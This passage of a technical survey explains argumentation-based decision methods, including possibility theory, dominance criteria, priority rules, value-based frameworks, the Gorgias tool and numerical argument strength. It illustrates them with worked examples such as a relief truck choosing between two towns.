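The 2004 paper derives its principles from possibility theory, which represents uncertainty by how compatible each state is with what the agent knows. The possibility π(s) of a state s ranges from 0, if the agent's information rules the state out, to 1, if the state is fully compatible with that information. At least one state has possibility 1, and several may, so possibilities need not add up to 1. The certainty of a claim is 1 minus the possibility that it is false.

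With utilities on the same scale, an option a has two values:

- Pessimistic value: E₋(a) = minₛ max(U(a, s), 1 − π(s))
- Optimistic value: E₊(a) = maxₛ min(U(a, s), π(s))

An option's pessimistic value is low if the option has a bad outcome in some quite possible state. The term 1 − π(s) reduces the effect of bad outcomes in barely possible states. The optimistic value is high if the option has a good outcome in at least one quite possible state.

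Suppose the relief agent weighs the two reports and gives "open" a possibility of 1 and "down" a possibility of 0.8. These are judgements about the bridge, and the second value is unrelated to the driver's reliability, which is also 0.8.

| Option | State | Utility | Possibility | max(U, 1 − π) | min(U, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | open | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| North | down | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
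| South | open | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| South | down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For each option, the pessimist takes the smaller figure in the fifth column, and so goes South, by 0.5 to 0.2. The optimist takes the larger figure in the last column and goes North, by 0.7 to 0.5. The pessimist would go North only if the possibility of "down" fell below 0.5. The optimist would go North whenever the possibility of "open" was above 0.5, whatever the possibility of "down". The expected-utility threshold of 5/7 applies to a probability, which these possibilities do not determine.

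Both formulas compare a utility with a degree of possibility or certainty, so someone must decide how the two scales match, for example that a certainty of 0.5 counts as much as a utility of 0.5. This comparison affects only the ranking of the options, whereas the earlier comparison of a reliability with a value could cancel a factual objection.

*Using arguments for making decisions* obtains the same values from arguments. The agent has beliefs, each with a certainty, and goals, each with a priority. The utility of an outcome is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal it misses. The truck's utilities result if the goals are that the supplies reach someone (priority 1), that North is supplied (0.5) and that South is supplied (0.3). A successful trip to North misses only the goal of supplying South, so its utility is 0.7. The agent's certainty that the bridge is open is 0.2, which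 is 1 minus the possibility of "down". It is fully certain of its other beliefs, such as that one truckload cannot serve both towns.

An argument for an option consists of consistent beliefs that, together with the option, prove that the option will reach certain goals. Its level is the certainty of its least certain belief. Its weight is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal it doesn't prove the option will reach, and its strength is the lower of level and weight. An argument against an option proves that the option will miss certain goals. Its weakness is 1 minus whichever is lower, the certainty of its least certain belief or the priority of the most important goal it proves the option will miss.

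| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the argument for | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weight of the argument for | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Strength of the argument for | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Argument against | South gets nothing | North gets nothing |
| Weakness of the argument against | max(0, 0.7) = 0.7 | max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 |

The strengths are the two pessimistic values, and the weaknesses are the two optimistic values. The pessimist therefore needs only arguments in favour, since a pessimist gives an option credit only for goals it provably reaches. The optimist needs only arguments against, since an optimist assumes that an option reaches a goal unless there is proof that it will not. Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex also point out this correspondence in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*.

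In the 2004 paper's example, someone decides under a cloudy sky whether to carry an umbrella, and staying dry is more important than having free hands. The pessimist takes the umbrella, while the optimist leaves it at home if the certainty that clouds bring rain is lower than the priority of free hands.

The paper states the agreement with possibility theory as two theorems, one for each attitude. Both require consistent beliefs, goals that do not contradict one another, and a common scale for certainty and priority. The theorem for the optimist is worded too loosely. An option's optimistic value depends on the strongest argument against it, but the theorem as printed requires only that some argument against it has the right weakness. This makes no difference when each option has only one argument against it, as in the umbrella and truck examples. A second gap is in the definition of an argument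 against an option. If the agent split its load between the towns, knowing that one of them would run short but not which, it could not prove that either particular goal would fail. There would then be no argument against splitting, even though its optimistic value would be lower.

Each criterion reduces an option to a single number, so it can also miss a clear advantage. Suppose a second way of supplying South is worth 0.9 if the bridge is open, because helpers can cross it to unload, and 0.5 if it is down. The second plan is never worse than the first, yet the pessimistic criterion gives both 0.5. The paper suggests breaking such ties with the optimistic value, which here favours the second plan by 0.9 to 0.5. It also proposes replacing single numbers with lists of values, an idea used in Amgoud's item-by-item comparison.

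### Decisions from contradictory beliefs

Classical possibility theory assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent. The main contribution of the argument-based version is that it also covers inconsistent beliefs. When beliefs conflict, factual arguments can attack each other, and they can attack a practical argument by contradicting one of its beliefs or predicted outcomes. The agent decides whether an attack succeeds by comparing the certainties of the two arguments, ignoring the importance of the goal at this stage. It then computes a grounded extension. An option is a candidate if at least one argument for it is accepted, and rejected if every argument for it is rejected. The agent ranks the candidates by the strength of their accepted arguments, as in the consistent case.

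Suppose the relief agent enters both reports as beliefs, "open" with a certainty of 0.8 and "down" with 0.6. The argument for North now uses the driver's report and has level 0.8, so it withstands the attack from "down". North and South are both candidates, with strengths of min(0.8, 0.7) = 0.7 and min(1, 0.5) = 0.5.

Even the pessimist now goes North, although it went South when "down" had a possibility of 0.8. Any method that only accepts or rejects reports discards the losing report completely, so the driver's report keeps its full certainty of 0.8. In the earlier calculation, the agent considered both reports together and was only 0.2 certain that the bridge was open. The argument-based method can therefore lead a cautious agent to take more risk than its evidence justifies.

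The definitions also need a correction for ties. They let an argument defend itself against any attacker of equal or lower certainty. Two contradictory reports of equal certainty would both defend themselves, and the agent would accept that the bridge is both open and down. Requiring the defender to be strictly more certain than the attacker leaves both reports undecided and makes South the only candidate.

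### Ranking reasons by the importance of goals

Amgoud and Prade compared their method with an earlier one from Bonet and Geffner's *Arguing for Decisions* (2013), a paper first presented in 1996. Bonet and Geffner wanted to describe how people make simple everyday decisions and to let programs make them the same way. Their model needs no numerical probabilities or utilities. The user ranks the goals by importance, marks each as something to achieve or to avoid, and classifies each relevant circumstance as likely, plausible or unlikely. Rules then link actions and circumstances to goals, such as "if the truck goes North and the bridge is open, North is supplied".

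A goal gives a strong reason for or against an action if a rule shows that the action is likely to bring it about and no rule of equal or higher priority plausibly prevents it. The reason is weak if the outcome is only plausible, and empty if the outcome is neither likely nor plausible. The agent starts with the most important goal, compares the reasons it gives for each action, and moves down to less important goals only if the actions tie.

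For the relief agent, supplying North is the more important goal. If the bridge is plausibly open, this goal gives a weak reason for going North and an empty one for going South, so the agent chooses North at the first comparison. It does not consider the strong reason for going South, because that reason is based on a less important goal. If the agent learns that the bridge is unlikely to be open, the reason for going North becomes empty and the agent chooses South.

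Bonet and Geffner derive the procedure from expected utility under two strong assumptions. They assume that a less important goal has negligible value compared with a more important one, and that unlikely possibilities are negligible too. The truck example does not satisfy the first assumption, because 0.7 is not vastly greater than 0.5. If the bridge has an even chance of being open, going North has an expected utility of 0.35, yet the procedure still selects it.

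Bonet and Geffner also describe a case where the second assumption fails. A patient will die without treatment, and the only available treatment has unpleasant side effects. If the treatment is unlikely to work, the model treats death as equally likely with or without it, bases its recommendation on the side effects, and recommends doing nothing. This means choosing certain death over very probable death with side effects, which they themselves call unreasonable. They suggest checking whether a small change in a judgement would abruptly change how important the deciding goal is. Here, changing "unlikely" to "plausible" shifts the deciding goal from avoiding side effects to avoiding death. The check shows that the recommendation is fragile but does not provide an alternative.

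The possibilistic criteria give a better answer here. Suppose that survival has priority 1, avoiding side effects has priority 0.3, and the treatment's success is possible to degree 0.1 and its failure to degree 1. Treating and doing nothing both have a pessimistic value of 0, but treating has an optimistic value of min(0.7, 0.1) = 0.1, while doing nothing has an optimistic value of 0. An agent that breaks ties by optimistic value would choose treatment.

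The simpler model has practical advantages. The time needed to find the best actions grows with the number of rules and the square of the number of actions. The procedure agrees with the model's formal semantics as long as no rule depends on a circumstance being false. This restriction is needed because the procedure does not reason by cases. For example, if one rule produces an outcome in rain and another produces it in dry weather, the procedure does not detect that the outcome is certain. Amgoud and Prade add that the model does not distinguish pessimists from optimists, and that each of its reasons concerns only one goal.

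### Winning by the goals an option meets

If the agent knows which goals each option meets, it can compare the options without any degrees at all. Matt, Toni and Vaccari, in *Dominant decisions by argumentation agents*, proposed agents that choose the option with more benefits than any other, and showed that such options correspond to admissible arguments. Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, define three criteria of this kind:

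- An option is strongly dominant if it meets every goal.
- An option is dominant if it meets every goal that any option meets.
- An option is weakly dominant if no other option meets all the same goals and at least one more.

In one example, a traveller is choosing a place to stay in London, and the goals are "cheap" and "near". The Imperial College halls meet both goals, the John Howard Hotel is only near, and the Ritz is neither, so the halls are strongly dominant. Without the halls, the John Howard is dominant but not strongly dominant, because no remaining option is cheap. In a third case, all three are available and clean, cleanliness is also a goal, and the halls are cheap but no longer near. The halls and the John Howard are then both weakly dominant, since each meets a goal that the other misses. The Ritz is not weakly dominant, because it meets only the cleanliness goal, which the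 other two also meet.

Fan and Toni prove that every strongly dominant option is dominant and every dominant option is weakly dominant. They also prove that if any option is strongly dominant, all three criteria select the same options, and if any option is dominant, dominance and weak dominance select the same options. All dominant options meet the same goals, so the agent may pick any of them. If no option is dominant, at least two weakly dominant options meet different sets of goals, and the agent needs a preference between goals to choose between them. The relief agent is in this position because each trip supplies a town that the other does not.

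For such cases, they let the agent rank sets of goals. The agent then prefers a weakly dominant option if, for each ranked set that the option misses and a weakly dominant rival meets, the option meets a set ranked at least as high that the rival misses. Ranking sets allows several lesser goals to outweigh a greater one. In one example, the first option meets g₂, g₄ and g₅, and the second meets g₂ and g₃. The agent ranks g₃ above g₄ alone and g₅ alone but below the two together, so it prefers the first option. Bonet and Geffner's ordering could not express this preference, since it considers the more important goal first, however important the lesser goals are together.

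Fan and Toni use assumption-based argumentation to turn these criteria into graphs. Arguments in this framework rest on assumptions, and one argument attacks another by proving the contrary of one of its assumptions. To test whether the halls are strongly dominant, the agent starts by assuming that they are. One argument attacks this by assuming that the halls are not cheap, and another by assuming that they are not near. Both objections fail because the halls are in fact cheap and near. The John Howard fails the same test because nothing defeats the objection that it is not cheap. In general, an option is strongly dominant if and only if the argument that it is strongly dominant belongs to an admissible set.

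The basic method needs a fixed table of which options meet which goals. The relief agent cannot fill in North's row until it knows whether the bridge is down. Fan and Toni therefore also allow rules with exceptions, such as "a trip to North supplies the town unless the bridge is down."

### Preferences that the semantics can miss

In *An abstract argumentation framework for decision making*, Vesic (2008) objects to the two-step method. Accepted arguments are supposed to support good options, but in the first step the agent accepts arguments for both good and bad options. The method also makes it hard to test whether one option is the best without ranking them all, or to work out how a new argument would change the ranking. Vesic instead uses the semantics to give each option a status directly. He studies in detail the case where there are no factual arguments and all arguments for different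 options attack each other, so the option with the strongest argument wins if that argument survives.

A one-step system can also handle the truck example if it uses preferences to decide which attacks succeed. The agent restores the attacks between "North" and "South", then drops South's attack on North because 0.7 exceeds 0.5. "Open" defeats "down", so the grounded extension is {open, North}, and the agent goes North without a separate comparison.

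*Extending argumentation to make good decisions* raises an objection to the one-step approach. It shows that Dung's semantics can give counter-intuitive decisions when the agent has preferences between arguments, because the semantics does not properly account for those preferences. *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* also gives an example in which using preferences to remove attacks leads to counter-intuitive extensions.

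A preference can have no effect on which option is chosen if the agent can compare only some of its arguments. Suppose each town has a medical argument and a food argument, and every argument for one town attacks every argument for the other. The agent ranks North's medical argument above South's but cannot compare any other pair, so it drops only the attack from South's medical argument on North's. South's food argument still defeats North's medical argument, and South's medical argument still defeats North's food argument. The two arguments for South therefore form a stable extension, as do the two for North, so the preference for North's medical argument does not decide between the towns.

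*Extending argumentation to make good decisions* addresses this with a new semantics, based on "super-stable extensions", that is intended to give preferences proper weight. Another approach is to compare whole extensions, which would let the medical preference favour North in this example. In *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues (2026) define a family of rankings over sets of arguments and propose principles that such rankings should satisfy.

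The two-step method uses preferences between practical arguments only in the second step, where no semantics can lose them, but that step then needs a principle that works with incomplete preferences. Amgoud's item-by-item comparison, for instance, requires the agent to sort each town's arguments and compare the strongest of each, which the agent in this example cannot do. It could compare medical arguments with medical arguments and food arguments with food arguments, but that additional rule would need justification.

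### Whether arguments add anything to known rules

Another objection is that the method only restates, as arguments, established rules for choosing among options with several criteria. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the field's own results. Fan and Toni prove that strong dominance corresponds to the conjunctive method, which selects options that meet a minimum standard on every criterion. Weak dominance is Pareto optimality, and their rule for ranked goals generalises the lexicographic method, which considers the most important criterion first. The 2004 theorems likewise show that arguments reproduce the two possibilistic criteria. *Extending argumentation to make good decisions* treats argumentation itself as a multi-criteria decision problem, so that results from decision theory apply to it.

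When the information is consistent, argument-based methods do choose the same options as the older rules, as the objection says. This agreement is partly deliberate, because it lets the existing justifications for the older rules apply to the argument-based methods too. The arguments are supposed to add an explanation of the choice. In *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation*, Amgoud and Prade (2006) complain that possibilistic decision theory compresses the whole process into a formula that doesn't show a user why one option is better than another.

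Fan and Toni distinguish lean explanations, which cite only the goals and options, from argumentative ones, which also display the reasoning. The lean explanation for choosing the halls, taken directly from the table of goals, is that they are cheap and near. The argumentative explanation is a tree of objections and replies, in which a fictional opponent questions whether the halls are cheap and near and a proponent shows that they are. Fan and Toni prove that the lean explanation can be extracted from the tree. The tree adds little for a user who only wants to know why the program chose the halls. It is more useful to someone who wants to check which criterion the program applied, or why a more complicated comparison came out as it did.

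The stronger reply is that the argument-based method can handle contradictory information. The conjunctive, Pareto and lexicographic methods all start from a table of how each option performs. The relief agent can't fill in that table until it decides what to believe about the bridge, and the first step of the argument-based method helps it decide. The agent could also use probabilities to settle the facts and then apply an ordinary decision rule, which would still take into account how strong the losing report was, but it lacked the necessary probabilities at the start.

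## Choosing by priority rules, context and values

The decision principles described so far stay the same from one decision to the next, but the people who run the relief operation may want priorities that depend on the situation. For example, medicine might normally outrank food, but food might outrank medicine during a famine. Kakas and Moraïtis (2003), in *Argumentation Based Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, let an agent's preferences change with its circumstances. They write the preferences as rules, which the agent can argue about just as it argues about options.

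### Priorities over rules, and priorities over priorities

In their framework, a policy has three levels. Object-level rules give reasons for or against options. Role priorities rank those rules by the relationship between the agents, such as superior and subordinate. Context priorities rank the role priorities by the situation. Their example is an employee who holds an object that a colleague has requested.

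| Level | Name | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object | request | If a colleague requests the object, give it |
| Object | need | If the employee needs the object, keep it |
| Role | rank | "Request" outranks "need" if the colleague is of higher rank |
| Role | rival | "Need" outranks "request" if the colleague's department is a competitor |
| Context | project | "Rank" outranks "rival" if the object is for a common project |
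| Context | urgency | "Rival" outranks "rank" if the employee needs the object urgently |

An argument in this framework is a set of rules, which may come from all three levels. One argument attacks another under two conditions:

1. They reach contrary conclusions, either about what to do or about which rule has priority.
2. If the argument under attack gives one of its rules priority over a rule of the attacker, the attacker must also give one of its own rules priority over a rule of its target.

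The second condition means that an attacker must be at least as strong as its target. An argument is admissible if it is consistent and attacks every argument that attacks it. A conclusion is sceptical if it holds in every maximal admissible set of rules and credulous if it holds in at least one. An agent has a clear choice when a conclusion is sceptical, but faces a dilemma when opposing conclusions are both credulous.

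Suppose that the colleague works in a competing department. In the table, each row adds one fact to the row above.

| New fact | Best case for giving | Best case for keeping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee has no need of the object | request | none | Give |
| The employee does need it | request | need, rival | Keep |
| The colleague is of higher rank | request, rank | need, rival | Dilemma |
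| The object is for a common project | request, rank, project | need, rival | Give |
| The employee's need is urgent | request, rank, project | need, rival, urgency | Dilemma |

The second row replaces the fact in the first. Once the employee needs the object, "rival" ranks "need" above "request". The case for giving has no priority rule of its own, so it cannot attack back. The colleague's higher rank provides one, and the two cases then attack each other. When there is a common project, the context priority "project" ranks the role priority "rank" above "rival", and the case for keeping can no longer attack back. Kakas and Moraïtis stop there, but their rules also determine the last row. An urgent need gives the case for keeping a context priority too, and no rule ranks "urgency" against "project".

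The layers can also interact in ways a designer might not expect. If a colleague of equal rank requests the object for a common project, the employee still keeps it, because "project" only strengthens "rank", and "rank" does not apply between equals.

### Assumptions that would change the choice

An agent often lacks one of the facts on which its priorities depend. Kakas and Moraïtis let the designer mark such facts as abducible, so that the agent may assume them provisionally. The agent then uses abduction, reasoning backwards from an option to assumptions that are consistent with what it knows and would make the option win. Kakas and Moraïtis call these assumptions strong supporting information if they make the option a sceptical conclusion, and weak if they make it only a credulous one.

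Suppose the employee needs the object and the colleague is of higher rank, but the employee does not know whether their departments compete. On this information, the employee should give the object away. Assuming that the departments compete brings in "rival" and creates a dilemma, which is weak support for keeping the object. Also assuming that the need is urgent brings in "urgency" and resolves the dilemma in favour of keeping the object, which is strong support. The employee now has a conditional decision and knows which two facts to check. Which to check first depends on the resources each check requires and how likely it is to change the choice.

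Kakas and Moraïtis use the same method when two of an agent's own policies conflict. For example, an agent's professional policy may favour a task for a colleague, while its "selfish" personality policy favours a task of its own. The agent suspends the decision, looks for assumptions that would weaken either conclusion, and checks them if it can. If its own task turns out to be urgent, the professional policy permits both tasks and the agent does its own. If time runs out and neither conclusion has been weakened, the agent follows a preference its designer set for such emergencies.

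They also allow an agent that cannot check an assumption to act on it anyway and offer it as an explanation. This is much harder to defend, because the agent can justify a choice by searching for assumptions that favour it and adopting them without evidence. The ban on attacks from practical arguments to factual ones does not prevent this, because the agent is filling a gap in its knowledge, not attacking a factual argument. A safer rule would let the agent use unchecked assumptions only to decide what to investigate.

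### A pattern for practical arguments

Priority rules determine which reason prevails, but they need not record why it is a reason. In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney make this explicit by building each practical argument on a fixed pattern. They start from a scheme by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, in which an agent ought to take an action if it is sufficient to achieve a goal the agent has.

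Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, object that "goal" is ambiguous here. Their example is someone in Liverpool who plans to catch a train to London to say goodbye to a friend leaving for Australia. If the point is to be in London, the alternative is to drive there. If the point is to see the friend, the two could meet at Heathrow Airport. If the point is friendship, a telephone call and an apology may be enough. They therefore divide the goal into three parts and add the facts on which the argument depends, so that a full argument has five elements:

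- R, the present circumstances as the agent believes them to be
- A, the action it should take
- S, the situation that the action will bring about
- G, the goal that this situation satisfies
- V, the value that makes the goal worth pursuing.

An argument of this form gives a presumption in favour of the action, which stands until someone raises a good objection. The objections come from a list of sixteen critical questions. Five of them concern language and logic, and the other eleven concern facts and choices. Take the argument that the bridge is open, so the agent should send the truck North, which will bring medicine to the clinic, so that the clinic can treat its patients, which promotes health. Six of the questions could produce these attacks on it:

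| Critical question | Possible attack |
|---|---|
| Are the believed circumstances true? | The bridge is down |
| Does the action have the stated consequences? | The medicine will spoil on the way |
| Are there other ways to realise the same goal? | A helicopter could bring the medicine |
| Does a side effect demote the same value? | The truck's crew may carry an infection into the clinic |
| Does a side effect demote some other value? | The long return trip makes the truck unavailable for two days |
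| Does the action preclude another that promotes some other value? | Families in South will go without blankets |

The agent can settle some of these disputes, such as whether the bridge is down, by investigating. But investigation cannot establish whether treating patients matters more than keeping the truck available, and rational agents may disagree about it. Atkinson and colleagues therefore recommend resolving disagreements about facts and language before disagreements about what is best.

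### How a ranking of values decides

*A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation*, by Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne, uses value-based argumentation frameworks, which Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, to resolve the remaining disagreements. Each argument x in the graph has a value η(x), and an audience is a complete ranking of the values by importance. Argument x defeats argument y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience does not rank η(y) above η(x). An attack between arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. The agent keeps only the successful attacks and computes a preferred extension.

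Atkinson and colleagues apply this to a classic moral dilemma. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets more. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. The main arguments are as follows.

| Name | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | Hal will die without insulin, so he should take Carla's | life | leave |
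| leave | The insulin is Carla's property, so Hal should not take it | property | take |
| risk | Taking the insulin would threaten Carla's life, so Hal should not take it | life | take |
| spare | Carla has ample insulin and will not die | truth | risk |

Factual arguments have the value "truth", which every audience ranks first. "Spare" therefore defeats "risk" whatever else the audience cares about, and the choice depends on the other two values:

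- If life ranks above property, the attack from "leave" on "take" fails and the reverse attack succeeds. Hal takes the insulin.
- If property ranks above life, "leave" defeats "take". Hal does not take the insulin.

The facts are the same in both cases. The original graph has an attack from "leave" to "take" but none in the other direction, although a footnote explains how one could arise. The reverse attack is needed because without it, an audience that ranks life first would accept both arguments and conclude that Hal should both take the insulin and leave it. The same fault appears when an agent drops a failed one-way attack between reports.

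A further argument is that Hal also respects Carla's property if he replaces the insulin afterwards. This argument promotes the same value as "leave", so it defeats "leave" for every audience, and Hal may take the insulin under either ranking. Looking for another option can be more useful than arguing about which value matters more.

Ranking truth first has one questionable consequence. Atkinson and colleagues also include the objection that Carla running out of insulin is only an assumption. This counts as a factual argument, so it would defeat "risk" even if nobody knew how much insulin Carla had. A serious danger to her life would then no longer count in the decision, merely because it was uncertain. "Spare" is a much better reply because it gives evidence that the danger does not exist.

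Bench-Capon proved that each ranking of values gives exactly one preferred extension, and that it is not empty, if the graph has no cycle of arguments that all share one value. The relief agent's two reports form such a cycle, since "open" and "down" attack each other and both have the value "truth". Ranking values cannot break that tie, so the agent must still use the reliability of its sources. The same problem arises in choosing between the towns if both deliveries promote saving lives.

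The method also ignores how much an action promotes a value. Atkinson and colleagues let an agent record this as a number from −1 to 1, but only the ranking of the values affects which attacks succeed. If health outranks keeping the truck available, one box of plasters for the clinic could justify losing the truck for two days. Several lesser values together also cannot outweigh a greater one.

### Uncertain facts and actions in sequence

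Nawab and colleagues work through a longer case, in which a head of department can afford to send two of three students to conferences. The second student has a paper ready for an expensive conference. The first and third, who have no papers, want to attend a cheaper one. The first has never attended a conference, while the third is experienced and an excellent networker. The values are the department's esteem, publication, the students' experience and their happiness.

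No argument attacks sending the second student to promote publication, so this student goes under every ranking. The other place depends on the ranking. If esteem comes first, the head asks the third student to write a paper, since an experienced student with a paper would do most for the department's reputation. If experience ranks above esteem, the head asks the first student instead, and sends that student whether or not the paper gets written.

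The head may also be unsure which students already have papers, which gives seven possible starting states. Nawab and colleagues suggest computing a preferred extension for each state and looking for actions that all of them justify, since this uncertainty doesn't affect those actions. There may be no such action for the relief agent. If the ranking favours North when the bridge is open, the agent should go North in that state and South in the other. It must then decide which state to believe in or find out more. The head of department can simply ask to see the papers.

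When several actions are acceptable, their order can still matter. Nawab and colleagues recommend considering whether an action would block the others if it failed, and whether it would open new opportunities or create new threats. For example, asking a student to write a paper creates a threat, because a student who writes one and then stays at home will be unhappy.

### What the designer has to supply

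All these methods need someone to write the priorities. Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis (2018), in *GORGIAS*, get them from the person who knows the subject or is responsible for the decision, such as a doctor, a user of a shopping assistant or, indirectly, a legislator. This person fills in a table in which each row lists a scenario and the options preferred in it. When rows that apply at the same time conflict, this person must consider the combined scenario, because the right answer may not follow from the separate rows. In their example, a shopper prefers lamb for special occasions and chicken when unwell, but fish when unwell on a special occasion.

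If the expert gives no priority for a conflict, the agent finds admissible arguments on both sides and reports a dilemma. Circular priorities can be worse, because they can leave the agent with no admissible option. Kakas and colleagues require only that no option is preferred to itself, so an expert could rank North above South, South above East (a third town), and East above North. Under the definition of attack given earlier, each town is then attacked by a stronger one that it cannot attack back. Value-based frameworks exclude circular rankings by definition, but the designer must then rank every value against every other.

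A complete default ranking can prevent dilemmas. Kakas and Moraïtis rank an agent's needs by the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from physiological needs and safety up to self-actualisation. A robot that is both low on energy and in danger recharges first, unless one of the listed exceptions applies. They prove that, for any two goals serving different needs, exactly one has an admissible argument in every situation. The agent can therefore always choose between two such goals, but its choice may be a bad one. With Maslow's ranking, the robot never puts helping others before its own critical safety, even to save a child, unless the designer anticipates that case and adds an exception for it.

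A complete ranking of values does not always produce a decision either. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) describe a robot that must fetch medicine from a pharmacy by one of three routes.

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
| By the road, crossing away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| By the road and crosswalk, then through water | privacy, safety | the robot's good condition |

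Their robot ranks safety first, then its own condition, then privacy, and takes the third route. They prove that within any one extension, all arguments for plans support the same plan, so the robot never receives two incompatible instructions at once. They also prove that the robot selects a plan if and only if at least one argument for a plan withstands the objections based on more important values.

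Suppose the robot ranked its condition above safety instead. The water then rules out the third route, the danger of the road rules out the second, and the garden route has no argument in its favour because it promotes no value. The robot stays at home, although all three routes would get the medicine and the garden route would harm only the robot's least important value. This happens because reaching the pharmacy does not itself count as an argument. A designer can fix this by making the user's health a value that every successful route promotes, and deciding where to rank it.

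Atkinson and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about fixing preferences in advance. They cite the philosopher John Searle, who holds that people's preferences typically result from practical reasoning, so an agent can't always start from them. A designer should therefore expect to revise the rules. The layered policies make some revisions easy. If the company in the first example decides that employees need only defer to their direct manager, Kakas and Moraïtis replace only the condition in "rank".

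Learning the right revision from feedback is harder. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) describes an algorithm that takes a set of arguments someone accepts and computes the preferences that would justify accepting them. Several sets of preferences may do so, and an agent may be unable to tell from one approved decision which set the person holds. Nawab and colleagues add that people may have good reasons to be inconsistent. A head of department who favoured one student's happiness last time may feel obliged to favour another's now, and an agent that treated the change as a correction would learn the wrong ranking.

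### Gorgias in use

Kakas and Moraïtis implemented their framework in a program, Gorgias, which has been available online since 2003. It takes a policy and a set of facts, and returns the options that have admissible arguments, together with those arguments. Writing policies for it originally required logic programming. A later tool, Gorgias-B, lets experts enter their preferences scenario by scenario, shows the conflicts that remain, and generates the code. *Web-Gorgias-B* (Spanoudakis, Kostis and Mania, 2021) moved the tool to a web page and let users name a default option for a scenario. Web developers, students and argumentation experts evaluated the new features.

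Kakas and colleagues review some fifteen years of applications, which differ greatly in how far anyone has tested them.

| Application | What it decides | Test or stage reached by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis | Which tests or treatment a patient needs | 600 patients at a hospital in Cluj-Napoca, Romania |
| *PORTRAIT* | Whether to include a mutual fund in a portfolio | Greek market data from 2006 to 2011 |
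| Firewall management | The order of a network's security rules | The security policy of a medium-sized company |
| Eye clinic | Which diseases are likely and how urgent they are | Prototype with over 3,000 rules |
| *MEDICA* | Which of six levels of access someone has to a medical file | Assessment by a focus group of specialists |

The firewall system automatically generated correct rule orderings and performed comparably to dedicated tools on specialised tasks. *PORTRAIT*'s portfolios did better than those built by traditional methods. This is the most direct evidence that a Gorgias policy can lead to better decisions, but it comes from one national market over six years. It also doesn't separate the benefit of argumentation from the quality of the investment rules, which might have done just as well in an ordinary program. The review gives the number of patients for the thrombosis system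 but not how often its advice was right. The eye clinic's 3,000 rules show that experts can write large policies with these tools, but not that the diagnoses are accurate.

In *Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making*, Spanoudakis, Kakas and Koumi show how Gorgias applications can explain their choices using the accepted rules. Object-level rules give the reasons for an option, priority rules show why those reasons prevail over the alternatives, and the explanation recommends checking any assumptions. For example, a social media assistant marks political posts from the user's manager as important if they are positive and hides them if they are negative. If the assistant does not know a post's tone, it can assume the post is negative and hide it, and the explanation recommends verifying that assumption.

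The most recent tool, *LLM-COGNICA* (Koumi and Kakas, 2026), uses a language model to translate a policy from ordinary English into a restricted form of English, which the system then converts into rules for Gorgias. In their example, an office accepts requests only from collaborating agents and returns any request without the necessary approvals. Gorgias rejects a request from an agent who is not a collaborator. If the agent is a collaborator but nobody has recorded whether the request has the approvals, Gorgias reports a dilemma and identifies the missing fact.

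This arrangement confines the language model's mistakes to the translation, where a person can read and correct them. In the paper's own example, the original policy requires all requests to go through the helpdesk, but the translation contains a rule to accept a request if it comes through the helpdesk. This turns a condition for submitting a request into a reason for granting it. Gorgias would apply the wrong rule as written, so someone should check the translation.

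## Scoring options with numerical argument strength

Numerical semantics give every argument a strength between 0 and 1. Objections lower an argument's strength, supporting arguments raise it, and the agent chooses the option whose argument has the highest final strength. The methods described earlier instead give each argument one of a few verdicts. Under those methods, a rejected report no longer counts at all, and a more important value completely overrides a less important one.

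### Two formulas for strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a function τ that gives each argument a base strength, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. If the argument is a report, its base strength can be the reliability of the source. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (Spaans, 2021) studies how to derive base strength from weights on an argument's premises and inference rules.

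A semantics then computes a final strength σ(a) for each argument a in two steps. The aggregation step combines the final strengths of the attackers and supporters into one number d, which is negative if the attackers prevail. The influence step moves the strength from τ(a) towards 0 or 1 by a fraction m of the distance:

- If d ≤ 0, σ(a) = τ(a) × (1 − m)
- If d > 0, σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × m

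*Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) presents the DF-QuAD semantics, designed to score decision options without the abrupt jumps that could occur in an earlier algorithm's scores. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) compares DF-QuAD with other semantics, including Potyka's own quadratic energy semantics. DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy semantics calculate d and m differently.

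| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| d | Product of (1 − σ) over the attackers, minus product of (1 − σ) over the supporters | Sum of σ over the supporters, minus sum of σ over the attackers |
| m | The size of d, ignoring its sign | d² / (1 + d²) |

An empty product is 1 and an empty sum is 0, so an argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base strength.

In the truck example, the base strengths are 0.8 for "open", 0.6 for "down", 0.7 for "North" and 0.5 for "South". As in the two-step method, the arguments for the two towns do not attack each other. To avoid a cycle, the agent keeps the driver's attack on the satellite report and drops the weaker attack in the other direction. DF-QuAD then gives:

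1. "Open" has no attacker left and stays at 0.8.
2. "Down" falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12.
3. "North" falls to 0.7 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.616.
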